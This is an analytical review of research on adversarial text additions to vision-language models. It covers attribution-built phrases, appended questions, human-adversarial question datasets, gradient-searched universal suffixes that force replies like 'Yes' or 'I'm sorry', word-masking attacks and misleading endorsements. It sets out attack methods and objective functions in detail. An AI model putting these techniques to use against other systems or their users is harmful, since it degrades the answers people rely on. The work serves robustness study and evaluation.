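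If a model chooses its words partly at random, the researcher should also ask each unchanged question twice as a control. If 4% of the answers differ between those two runs, an added phrase that changes 5% has had almost no effect.

Researchers should also choose the phrases on one set of questions and measure the damage on another. Of twenty equally harmful phrases, one will look worst by chance, and its score on the questions used to select it will exaggerate its effect. Zhang and colleagues, for example, selected their abstention instructions on a separate development set.

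Each question is asked with and without the phrase, and comparing the two answers to each question makes small effects easier to detect. If the phrase makes 10% of the answers to VizWiz's 4,319 validation questions switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is at most 0.5 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples could more than double that error.

The last requirement is that people still understand the question the same way. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 vision-language models and found that they handle simple rephrasing better than changes that alter the expected answer. A phrase that subtly changes the question's meaning could therefore make a model look fragile when it has only answered a different question.

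For VizWiz, the check would need to do more than ask people whether the old answer is still correct, because ten annotators seldom agree even on the original question. One group could answer the questions with the added phrase while another answers the unchanged questions. If the first group disagrees with the original annotators no more often than the second does, and writes "unanswerable" no more often, the phrase is harmless. The comparison should be based on meaning rather than exact wording, since "in not many words" may well lead people to write "pills" where they would otherwise have written "citalopram 20mg tablets".

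## How else can damaging additions be found?

An attacker who writes a phrase from high-attribution words needs the model's gradients and some skill at making the words sound harmless. Researchers have also made VQA models fail by appending related questions, by letting people question a live model until it got something wrong, and by searching automatically for damaging tokens. These methods differ in what the attacker must know, whether the result reads naturally, and whether one addition works on many images.

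| Route | What the attacker needs | Does it read naturally? | Does one addition work on many images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from high-attribution words | Gradients of the model, or perhaps of a similar one | Yes | Yes |
| Appended related questions | A large collection of questions | Each question does, but four in a row do not | Yes, but every main question needs its own |
| People questioning a live model | The model's answers | Yes | No, each question belongs to one picture |
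| Automatic search for tokens | Usually gradients | Rarely | Partly |
| Words ranked by masking | A similar model and a collection of captions | Not always | Yes |

### Appended questions

In *Robustness Analysis of Visual QA Models by Basic Questions*, Huang, Dao and colleagues (2017) proposed adding other questions on the same subject after the main question. They reasoned that questions less similar to the main one would disturb a model more, so they needed a way to rank questions by similarity.

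Huang, Dao-Duc and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Framework for Robustness Analysis of Visual QA Models*, describe the ranking in full. They collected 186,027 questions from the VQA dataset and used a sentence encoder to turn each into a vector of 4,800 numbers. They then looked for a weighted mix of these questions that comes close to the main one:

$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Ax - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1.$$

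Here $b$ is the vector of the main question, the columns of $A$ are the vectors of the collected questions, and $x$ holds the weights. The second term penalizes weight, so most questions get a weight of zero. A question's weight is its similarity score. For "How old is the car?", the top three are "How old is the truck?" (0.295), "How old is this car?" (0.240) and "How old is the vehicle?" (0.142). "What is lifting the car?" ranks 21st, with 0.015.

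The ranking can place a less similar question above a near-duplicate of the original. For "What is the cat sitting on?", "What's the cat sitting on?" ranks tenth, below "What is the giraffe sitting on?" Huang and colleagues attribute this error to the sentence encoder. The formula may also contribute, because once one question covers most of the meaning, a near-duplicate adds little and so gets little weight.

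In *Improving Visual Question Answering Models through Robustness Analysis and In-Context Learning*, Huang, Alfadly and colleagues (2023) appended the three most similar questions to each test question, then tried the next three, and so on down to the 21st. The three most similar lowered the accuracy of six models by 5.9 to 13.6 points, and the last three lowered it by 11.6 to 18.8 points. MUTAN with attention, one of the more accurate models, fell from 66.0% to 56.9% with the first three and to 52.5% with the last three. The researchers added three questions at a time because many models accepted at most 26 words. Any truncation would cut the additions first, since they come last, and would make the attack look weaker.

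The attacker needs no access to the model. The choice of additions depends only on the main question, so the same three work for any picture. But they do less damage than the attribution-guided prefixes, which were four to six words long and lowered the accuracy of Kazemi and Elqursh's network by 26 to 29 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

This difference makes sense if a model uses the first words of a question mainly to determine what type of answer to give. "How old is the truck?" calls for the same type of answer as "How old is the car?", while "in not many words" may suggest a different one. Huang and colleagues also ran a version that can test this idea, choosing the additions only from yes/no questions. The table shows the accuracy of MUTAN with attention, in percent, by type of main question.

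| Three questions added | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 38.4 | 56.7 |
| Most similar of any type | 68.7 | 35.6 | 51.5 |
| Most similar yes/no questions | 71.9 | 28.9 | 44.0 |

In all six models, yes/no additions reduced accuracy less on yes/no questions and more on "other" questions than additions found by searching all questions. Yes/no additions are probably also less similar to a question like "What color is the car?", which could explain the larger loss on "other" questions. This lower similarity can't easily explain the smaller loss on yes/no questions, because the search through all questions could have picked the same yes/no additions. These results are some of the better evidence for the answer-type explanation, although they are indirect.

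It is less clear that the models are at fault. Someone who hears four questions in a row may reasonably wonder which one to answer. Huang and colleagues expect people to answer correctly anyway, but in their earlier paper they write that dissimilar extra questions "will mislead the person". They report no test with people in either paper. Mudrakarta and colleagues call their prefixes "perhaps a more natural and targeted approach", which seems fair.

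Related questions can also help. Huang and colleagues report in 2023 that selected related questions raised a model's accuracy. Their robustness score would count even this as damage, because it uses the absolute difference between the two accuracies:

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{|\Delta|}}{\sqrt{m} - \sqrt{t}}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy in points, $t = 0.05$ and $m = 20$. MUTAN's drop of 9.1 points gives a score of 0.34. Any drop of 20 points or more gives 0, so the score could not distinguish between the three attribution-guided prefixes.

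### People who question a model until it fails

In 2021, two groups published datasets of questions that people had written while trying to make a live model fail. In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues showed workers a picture and gave them up to five tries to write a question that the model would answer wrongly. Each question went to one of three models, chosen at random so that the workers would not exploit the quirks of a single one. Nine other people then answered each question that a model had answered wrongly, and the researchers removed questions with too little agreement or confidence.

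They ran three rounds and retrained the models on the earlier questions after each. This produced 243,000 questions about 37,900 pictures, including questions the models answered correctly. Workers needed an average of 1.6 tries in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the retraining didn't make their task noticeably harder. UNITER-B, one of the attacked models, scored 72.7% on VQA v2 and 18.8% on the new test questions. The new questions were also hard for BUTD, a model that nobody had attacked during the collection. Its score fell from 67.6% to 19.7%.

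In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had workers write questions to fool one model, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge. Of the 75,669 questions they wrote, 28,522 fooled the model and passed a check by other workers. Finding one took about five tries and four minutes. The model's accuracy was 73.6% on VQA v2 and 10.3% on the new questions.

The second figure exaggerates the weakness, since the dataset contains only questions that this model had failed. When Sheng and colleagues trained the same architecture again from a different random start, it scored 26.6%. That is far below the 91.2% that people reached, and slightly below the 27.4% one gets by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. The retrained model fell below that baseline because of yes/no questions, on which it scored 52.7%, while always answering "no" would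 have scored 62.3%. On the other types of question, it did slightly better than the baseline.

These scores are dated, since they describe models from 2021 and earlier. They also don't measure sensitivity to added words. Li and colleagues sorted 300 questions from each round by type and found that about 30% required counting, 21% involved relations between objects and 15% required reading text in the picture. One question from Sheng and colleagues was how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie. The right answer is 4, but three models answered 1, 1 and 2. The wording is harmless, and the difficulty lies in the picture. Such a question also can't be reused on another picture.

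The procedure could still be adapted to find additions. Workers would see a question that the model answers correctly, and they could only add words that leave the right answer unchanged. They would need access only to the model's answers, and their additions would probably sound natural. Neither group tried this, so it is unknown how many attempts a successful addition would take.

Li and colleagues compared their workers with automatic methods that rewrite a question or replace its words, using questions about 5,000 pictures. TextFooler, which substitutes similar words, needed 39.5 tries on average and fooled the model in 1.4% of cases. A method that rephrases questions by translating them into another language and back succeeded in 11.6%. A third method had a success rate of 88.6%, but it skipped 94.8% of the questions because it attacked only those with more than ten words. Replacing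 words also risks changing the right answer. For example, "window" and "skylight" are close in meaning, but a picture may show only one of them.

### Searching for tokens automatically

An automatic search usually starts from a target output, such as "Yes", and looks for added tokens that make the model more likely to produce it. The search minimizes the loss

$$L(s) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid I, q, s, y_{<i}),$$

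where $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $s$ the added tokens and $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the target. If the target is one token and its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.5, the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.7.

Trying every suffix is impossible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ suffixes of ten tokens. Gradients show which small changes would lower the loss, but a token can't change slightly. Some methods therefore try many swaps and keep the best. Others replace each token with a weighted blend of all tokens in the vocabulary. The weights can change gradually, so the search can follow the gradient, and at the end it keeps the token with the largest weight in each position.

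In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) use blends of this kind to find one suffix that works across images. Because a suffix fitted to a single image may depend on what that image shows, they alternate between altering the training image to make the current suffix fail and adjusting the suffix until it works on the altered image. In their comparison, a suffix trained instead on 1,000 ordinary images levelled off at a lower success rate.

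The method was tested on four open vision-language models. An attack counts as successful if the model's reply matches the target. The table gives the success rates on photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Target | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the models gave these replies without a suffix. This matters most for "Yes", which is often the right answer to a question about a photograph, so the rate of 0.36 on LLaVA-1.5 could mean that the suffix had no effect. The results for "I'm sorry" are more convincing, because a model would seldom begin its answer to an ordinary question that way. They also suggest that a suffix found by search can push a model towards declining to answer, much as Halbe's phrases did, though a model might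 apologize and then answer anyway.

All four models date from about 2023, so the results show little about current ones. The attacker also needs full access to the model. Zeng and colleagues report some success on models they had not used in the search, but limited transfer between very different architectures and limited success on commercial models such as GPT-4V.

The example suffixes are strings of unrelated words and fragments, although one term in the loss rewards fluent text. Prompts with these suffixes had a perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, of about 865. The figure was about 27 for TAP, a method in which a language model proposes and revises readable prompts. TAP did almost as well as the suffixes on LLaVA-1.5, with a success rate of 0.33 for "Yes".

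Readable text isn't necessarily harmless, however. A search that only rewards the reply "Yes" may find a prompt that asks for "Yes", and a model that then answers "Yes" is following an instruction. Even the gibberish examples for that target contain the word "yes". A search for adversarial additions in the strict sense would have to forbid such hints and check with people that the right answer stays the same.

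Some searches alter the vectors that represent the prompt instead of adding words to it. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, combine a small shift in these vectors with noise in the image. They describe the attack as using only queries to the model, but a user who can only type can't shift the vectors. Their main results are for both changes together and don't show how much damage the vector shift does alone.

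### Ranking words by masking them

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, rank words in a way that closely resembles attribution. They hide one word of a caption at a time and measure how far the caption's representation moves from those of the full caption and the image. They take the words that cause the largest shifts as candidates, substitute them for words in other captions, and measure the shift again. They keep the candidates with the largest overall effect.

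The first step works like the deletion test for attribution, so it has the same problem with words that interact or duplicate each other. The second step improves on ranking words by their scores alone, because it directly tests whether a word that matters in one sentence also disturbs others. The attacker needs a similar model and a set of captioned images, but no access to the target.

Zhang, Bai and Huang's attack replaces one word of the text rather than adding to it, and they tested it on matching captions with images, locating objects and captioning, not on VQA. In the matching task, they also ran the word attack without the accompanying image attack. They chose the words using one version of CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space. When models had to find the image for a caption, the word attack succeeded in 68% of cases on that version and in 58% to 75% on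 six other models. The image attack alone succeeded in 89% of cases on the original model but in only 21% and 24% on the two models that were not versions of CLIP. Word replacements therefore seem to transfer between models better than image noise does.

Part of this result may be trivial, though, because the stronger version of the attack replaces the most important word of the caption. If "dog" disappears from "a dog on a beach", a model that picks a different beach picture has made no mistake. The ablation has no control that replaces the same word with an arbitrary one, so it can't separate the effect of the attack's chosen replacement from the effect of losing the original word.

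For VQA, one could mask each word of many questions, record how much the probability of the answer changes, and build content-free phrases from the words with the largest effects. This would need only the model's output probabilities.

### What attribution still offers

Attribution narrows the search for damaging additions. Sixty function words can fill four positions in about 13 million ways, but the ten words with the highest attribution scores can fill them in only 10,000. A person can quickly discard most of those as bad English, leaving readable phrases like "in not many words".

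The scores also suggest why a phrase works, which can be tested. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this with some of Jia and Liang's failed attacks on reading comprehension. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the added sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the model. "Melfi" had a high attribution in the question but was missing from the added sentence. When they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi", the attack worked. They give five such repairs, presumably selected for illustration, and in three of them they also moved the sentence to the front. Still, changing one word and seeing the predicted effect is better evidence than a high score alone.

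A suffix found by search comes with no explanation of why it works. Deleting its tokens one at a time shows which ones matter, but knowing that a meaningless fragment is essential doesn't help a developer much in predicting which ordinary questions will fail. But if the developer knows that the word "many" pushes a model towards answering with a number, they can predict that it may fail on a question such as "What color are the many balloons?" and test it.

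Attribution can also be used with the other methods. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), a study of text-only question answering, combined model visualizations with adversarial questions written by human experts. A VQA version could show people which words of a question the model relies on while they try harmless additions. Comparing their success with that of people who see only the model's answers would measure how much the attributions help.

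## Do current vision-language models still change their answers when words are added?

Current models still change their answers when words are added, but most of the measured losses are well below those of 2018. The most relevant newer studies tested related changes (details added to the question, irrelevant sentences, rewordings and different answer instructions) rather than reusing phrases such as "in not many words".

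### Details added to the question

Shah and colleagues ran the closest test in 2025. They took 1,000 questions from VQA v2 and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write two kinds of modifier for them. A visual modifier describes an object, so "Is there a coffee cup?" becomes "Is there a white coffee cup?" A relational modifier gives a location, so "Is the dog skateboarding?" becomes "Is the dog skateboarding on the sidewalk?" Each model then answered the questions with its own modifiers and those from the other two.

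Half of the questions had a number, "yes" or "no" as the answer, so Shah and colleagues could score them exactly. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost on these questions, in percent, first with visual modifiers and then with relational ones.

| Modifiers written by | GPT-4o's loss | Gemini's loss | Claude's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.06 / 2.91 | 8.71 / 7.08 | 4.86 / 3.78 |
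| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.22 / 8.22 | 11.44 / 13.07 | 8.91 / 6.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.26 / 3.18 | 5.17 / 6.26 | 1.35 / 3.51 |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 cases, by at most 13.07%, and rose by 0.26% in the other. The average drop was 5.8%. Its size depended about as much on which model wrote the modifiers as on which model answered the questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2% with Claude's modifiers and 9.3% with Gemini's. Among the answering models, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.9% and Gemini's by 8.6%.

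Shah and colleagues checked the changes with McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. Most changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, except those for GPT-4o with its own or Claude's modifiers and for Claude with its own, so the small gain could easily be noise.

GPT-4o rated each answer to the open-ended questions from 1 to 10 for its similarity to human answers. The ratings fell in all 18 cases, by 1.96% to 8.72%. These figures are less reliable, partly because GPT-4o was rating some of its own answers.

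The human check is also fairly weak. According to the printed instructions, three crowdworkers saw the original question with its answer and judged whether the same answer was correct for the modified question. People who have just seen the answer "yes" may accept it even if they would have hesitated to give it themselves. The check also doesn't measure how often people get the modified questions wrong, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 5.8%.

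People may also forgive a detail that is slightly wrong. In *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, a follow-up from October 2026, the same researchers had models add details to questions without seeing the picture, so many of the details were false. One question became "Is the woman holding a blue donut with her hands?" People answered "yes" and GPT-4o answered "no". The models agreed with people in 86% to 92% of cases where people said "no" to such a question, but in only 45% to 63% of cases where people said "yes".

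If the donut isn't blue, "no" is a defensible answer. The crowdworkers in 2025 may have approved some slightly inaccurate modifiers, which a model then took literally. Some of the measured loss could come from such answers, and it would be harsh to count them as errors.

The follow-up also repeated the main test on the same three models and on LLaVA-7B, an open model. Most results were similar to those of 2025, ranging from a gain of 3.13% to a loss of 17.56%. The exception was GPT-4o, which reportedly lost 38.08% with Gemini's modifiers, after losing 8.22% the year before. The 38.08% is probably a mistake, because it doesn't fit the reported test statistic of 15.05. If GPT-4o originally got three quarters of the 480 questions right, a 38% loss would be a net change of about 137 answers, and the statistic would have to be at least $137^2/480 \approx 39$.

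The idea of adding modifiers goes back to Britton, Sarkhel and Venugopal (2022). For *Question Modifiers in Visual Question Answering*, they had crowdworkers write modifiers and studied their effect on LXMERT, a 2019 model. The follow-up reused 500 of their yes/no questions. All four models were more accurate with human-written modifiers than with model-written ones. The human-written modifiers were also shorter, averaging 2.1 words, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 for the model-written ones. Tests with model-written modifiers may therefore exaggerate the effect of human-written ones.

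### Irrelevant sentences

Unlike an added detail, an irrelevant sentence gives the model nothing more to check in the picture, so it is more like a content-free phrase, though much longer.

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added unrelated Wikipedia sentences, averaging about 21 words, to the end of yes/no questions from four benchmarks. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and InternVL3-8B. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 10.6 points, and between 2.3% and 20.5% of the answers changed. On one benchmark, InternVL3 changed 5.6% of its answers while its accuracy rose by half a point, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed these changes.

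Introducing the sentence with the words "The following caption is possibly related to the image:" could lower accuracy far more. On MME, a benchmark with equally many "yes" and "no" answers, Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 87.6% to 60.1%. It changed 42.0% of its answers, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so nearly all the changes were from "yes" to "no". InternVL3 lost only 3.7 points on the same test, about as much as without those words.

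Wang and colleagues also tried the introduction with no sentence after it. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, this changed 13.5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, and a more neutral introduction changed 6.7%. This is probably the closest modern test of a content-free suffix, although it is unusual for a prompt to introduce a caption and then not include one.

The figures for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE are inconsistent. When both the introduction and the sentence were added, 2.3% of answers changed in the main results, but 16.5% changed in a later comparison of prompt variants. Differences within the later comparison are presumably more reliable than its absolute numbers. In that comparison, the same text changed 3.7% of the answers when it came before the question and 16.5% when it came after. Suffixes also harmed Q+I+A more than prefixes did in Halbe's experiment, but that might be due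 to its LSTM, which LLaVA lacks.

To explain which answers change, Wang and colleagues define the margin of an answer as

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

so that the model says "yes" when $m$ is positive. They found that the margin with the added text is roughly a linear function of the margin without it:

$$m_{\text{added}} \approx a\,m_0 + b.$$

For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, with the introduced sentence after the question, $a$ is about 0.55 and $b$ about −1.05. The added text shrinks the model's preference by almost half and then shifts it towards "no". On this fit, it would turn a "yes" into a "no" whenever $m_0$ is between 0 and $-b/a \approx 1.9$, which means the model originally gave "yes" a probability between 50% and about 87% (counting only the two answers). It would never turn a "no" into a "yes".

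The line fits well ($R^2$ = 0.90), but it describes the average, not every question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added words take up part of the model's attention, which weakens the evidence from the picture, and also bias the answer themselves. Their derivation assumes that the attention scores of the original words stay about the same, so it makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove that this mechanism causes it.

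Models also differ a lot in how much accuracy they lose when distracting text is added. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues added sentences written by GPT-3.5 to school science questions, as in "The Earth is actually flat. Which property matches this object?" All 15 models they tested this way became less accurate. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini (listed in the results table as "GPT-4o mini") lost 0.4 points, GPT-4o lost 2.0, and the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 lost 9.05. The 8- and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 lost only 1.2 and 2.4 points.

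When the question already came with a useful hint and the distracting text went into that hint, the losses ranged from 1.0 to 8.25 points. Not all of the text was harmless, though, since some of it contradicted the question's content or pointed to a wrong answer. For the reasoning model VL-Rethinker, non sequiturs cost no accuracy at all, sentences classed as irrelevant cost 1.3 points, and contradictory ones cost 3.0 points. (The paper's other figures for this model don't add up. It supposedly lost 5.75 points overall while only 2.87% of its answers went from right to wrong. The ordering may still be informative.)

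Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, found a similar pattern in newer open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They kept the picture, question and options the same and varied only an accompanying text. Irrelevant text usually made little difference. Text that falsely described the picture to support one wrong option lowered accuracy by up to 53.1%. Larger models were not reliably more robust to such text.

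Such a text gives the model false evidence, which a person who couldn't see the picture clearly might also believe. The phrases that did the most damage in 2018 meant almost nothing, and the contrast suggests that current models respond mainly to what the added words mean.

Tests on the newest models use this kind of misleading text. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added a written endorsement of a wrong option and marked that option in the image. The table shows how often three recent commercial models switched to the endorsed answer, counting only questions they had answered correctly without the endorsement. A dash means no result.

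| Task | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of polygons | 12 of 34 | 15 of 36 | 20 of 42 |
| Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | 2 of 49 | – |
| Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 of 21 | – |

The task seems to matter more than the model. Both models that judged art style and similarity changed their answers almost every time on those tasks, perhaps because such judgments are less certain, but they hardly ever did on the photographs. The samples are small, and these runs don't separate the effect of the words from that of the mark.

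Rahimiakbar and colleagues compared the mark alone with the mark plus the text on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model also from 2026. Adding the text raised the number of switches from 8 to 24 out of 48 polygons, and from 0 to 8 out of 45 photographs. So added words can still change a current model's answers, at least when the words recommend a wrong answer.

### Rewording the question

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, reworded the question instead of adding to it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

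They produced ten rewordings of each question and measured how much the answers varied with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the eleven versions (the original and the ten rewordings) that received the answer $a$. If all eleven answers agree, $H$ is 0, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call the question stable. If one of the eleven differs, $H$ is already about 0.30. For two possible answers the maximum is about 0.69, when the answers split as evenly as possible.

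Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave stable answers to 67% of the questions in NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 simple but tricky questions about photographs. A question counts as unstable if even one of its eleven answers differs, so the model may change its answers less often than this figure suggests. If changes were independent and equally likely for every question, a 4% chance of a change per rewording would produce this result. Changes are probably concentrated in certain questions, which would make the average chance higher.

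The language model Qwen3-8B was told to reword the questions without changing their meaning, but it may not always have succeeded. If a rewording asks for something slightly different, a changed answer may be correct, so the true share of stable questions could be somewhat higher than 67%.

Stable answers were more often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 0.85 on the stable questions and 0.787 on all questions, which implies about 0.66 on the unstable ones. Still, 15% of the stable answers were wrong. A model can be consistently wrong, for example when it misreads the picture the same way each time.

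A model's confidence seems to predict only partly whether its answer is stable. Wang and colleagues found that answers with a small margin are the most likely to flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between stability and confidence for small changes to the image, but only 0.28 for rewordings, so a model can apparently be quite sure of its answer to one wording and still give a different answer to another.

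The stability of small models' answers can help predict whether a larger model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which questions several open models gave stable answers to, then trained a linear classifier on this data to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. They set the threshold so that 92% of the answers it approved were right. At that precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

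Gemini was right on 82% of the questions. Out of 1,000 answers, the classifier would therefore approve about 357, of which 328 would be right. Using Gemini's confidence instead would approve only about 187 at the same error rate. The classifier probably works because some questions are hard for every model. But it also used the models' stability under changes to the image, so the result doesn't show how well rewordings alone would work. The main results for Gemini and GPT-4o themselves also concern changes to the image, so it remains unclear how stable these two models are when the question is reworded.

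Some evidence comes from medicine, where *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that even the most capable general-purpose models it tested change some answers when clinical questions are reworded with the same meaning. The differences between types of rewording were larger than the differences between most of the models.

### Changing the instruction

Most evaluations put an instruction after the question, such as "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) kept the questions unchanged and tested 61 versions of this instruction on ten models, using up to three multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy changed by as much as 15% for certain models and instructions, but the usual effect was much smaller. The median standard deviation within a group of similar instructions was 0.78 points.

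Many of the 61 instructions are not neutral, however. One claims that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. Another tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details, and it cut the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro roughly in half. That drop is little evidence of fragility, because the models did what the instruction asked. Bad grammar and stray punctuation are closer to a harmless change, and they mostly did not hurt these two models, though they did hurt the open models.

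On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest instruction, quoted above, and averaged 57.8% over all versions after the highest and lowest tenths of the scores were dropped. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that the two commercial models generally did better when they had room to reason and worse when they had to reply with only a letter.

This suggests that "in not many words" might hurt a current model in a different way. The model may treat the phrase as an instruction to answer at once and skip reasoning that it needed. The 2018 network had never learned to follow instructions, so it could only misread the phrase as part of the question. The errors should differ too. A model that reasons too little would probably miscount the fruit or misjudge its colour, but it would be unlikely to answer "1" when asked for a colour.

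### How much has changed since 2018?

In Mudrakarta and colleagues' experiment, adding a single attack phrase lowered the network's accuracy by 25.6 to 29.4 points, or 42% to 48% of its original value. In Shah and colleagues' test, the average loss was 5.8% and the largest was 13.07%. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so the smaller losses don't show that models have become several times more robust.

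The biggest difference is how the researchers chose the words. Mudrakarta and colleagues built their phrases to exploit the weaknesses of one particular network. The 2025 modifiers came from models instructed to keep the question natural and its answer the same. The 2018 control phrases, such as "tell me", are a fairer comparison. They reduced the network's accuracy by 9% to 18%, and next to those figures the improvement looks real but much smaller. Even this comparison is loose, because "white", unlike "tell me", adds something to check in the picture.

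The tasks also differ. The older network chose among 3,000 answers, so an answer disrupted by the added words was nearly always wrong, whereas on yes/no questions such an answer is still right about half the time. To allow for this, one can measure how much of a model's advantage over a trivial strategy the added words remove. On MME, always answering "no" would score 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B beat that by 37.6 points, and the introduced Wikipedia sentence removed 27.5 of them, or 73%. In 2018, "what is the answer to" removed about 86% of what the older network gained from having the question.

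So at least one vision-language model, from 2024, lost nearly as large a share when a fixed introduction and a random sentence were added, neither of them tuned to that model. InternVL3 lost about a tenth of its advantage on the same test. Because models differ this much, a general statement about "current models" is risky. Most of the detailed evidence also concerns models that are one or more generations old.

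None of these studies used attributions to build harmless phrases against a recent model, as the 2018 attack did against older ones. Averages over ordinary modifiers and random sentences can't show how much damage a well-chosen phrase would do. The tests also mostly require a yes, a no, a number or an option letter, so they show little about whether added words make a model abstain, which was the main effect Halbe found on the questions from blind people.

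## Why does wording switch abstention on and off, and can that be fixed?

Current vision-language models rarely abstain unless the prompt tells them they may. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark, VAD-R, to measure how much the prompt matters. It has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, and half ask for something the photograph doesn't show clearly enough, such as the number on a distant billboard.

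Eleven models received the test questions in two modes. In direct mode, the input was only the picture and the question. In judgment mode, the model had to answer yes or no to "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The table shows the results in percent, first in direct mode and then in judgment mode.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Accepts answerable questions |
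|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4 / 78.0 | 100 / 77.2 |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3 / 94.9 | 98.0 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 22.0 / 86.0 | 100 / 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 11.9 / 89.4 | 100 / 90.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 14.6 / 98.7 | 96.7 / 38.4 |

Part of the change is a general tendency to reject questions, whether or not they are answerable. In judgment mode, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly all unanswerable questions, but also 62% of the answerable ones. Still, the share of correct decisions rose from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones, so the models can partly tell the two kinds of question apart.

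The direct-mode figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Of the 150 unanswerable test questions, 63 ask for a count, and no model abstained on more than 13% of those. People often estimate when they can't count exactly, but the AI model that classified the replies counted only refusals for lack of evidence as abstentions. On unanswerable questions about location, Qwen3.6-27B abstained 71% of the time even in direct mode. AI models also wrote and checked the questions, although a human expert confirmed 93 of 100 sampled annotations. The three closed models are their makers' smaller ones, so the strongest models may do better.

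### What the hidden states contain

When a model answers an unanswerable question, it may have failed to detect that the evidence is missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. To find out which, He and Chen examined the hidden states of two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a token. They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins.

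For each layer, they averaged the hidden states of the answerable training questions ($\mu_A$) and of the unanswerable ones ($\mu_U$). The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the position of a new question along it gives a score:

$$z = \frac{(h - m)\cdot d}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of the new question, $m$ is the midpoint between the two averages, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

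He and Chen evaluated the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 50%. In a late layer of the smaller model, the scores in judgment mode reached 92.0%. They then applied the direction from judgment mode to hidden states from direct mode, and it still reached 90.0%. The figure for the larger model was 94.0%. The hidden states therefore encode answerability in the same direction whether or not the model is prompted to judge it.

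The smaller model nevertheless abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable questions in direct mode. Even in judgment mode, its spoken verdict was right just 74.7% of the time, while a linear classifier reading its hidden states scored about 92% on macro-F1, a measure that weights both classes equally. (The 92% is slightly flattering, since it comes from the best layer on the questions used to tune the classifier.)

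A classifier can predict whether a question is answerable from the hidden states of two related models. But it learned what to look for from 1,226 labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the models use this information or "know" that they can't answer. He and Chen suspect that ordinary training rewards answering so heavily that this information has no effect on the reply. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

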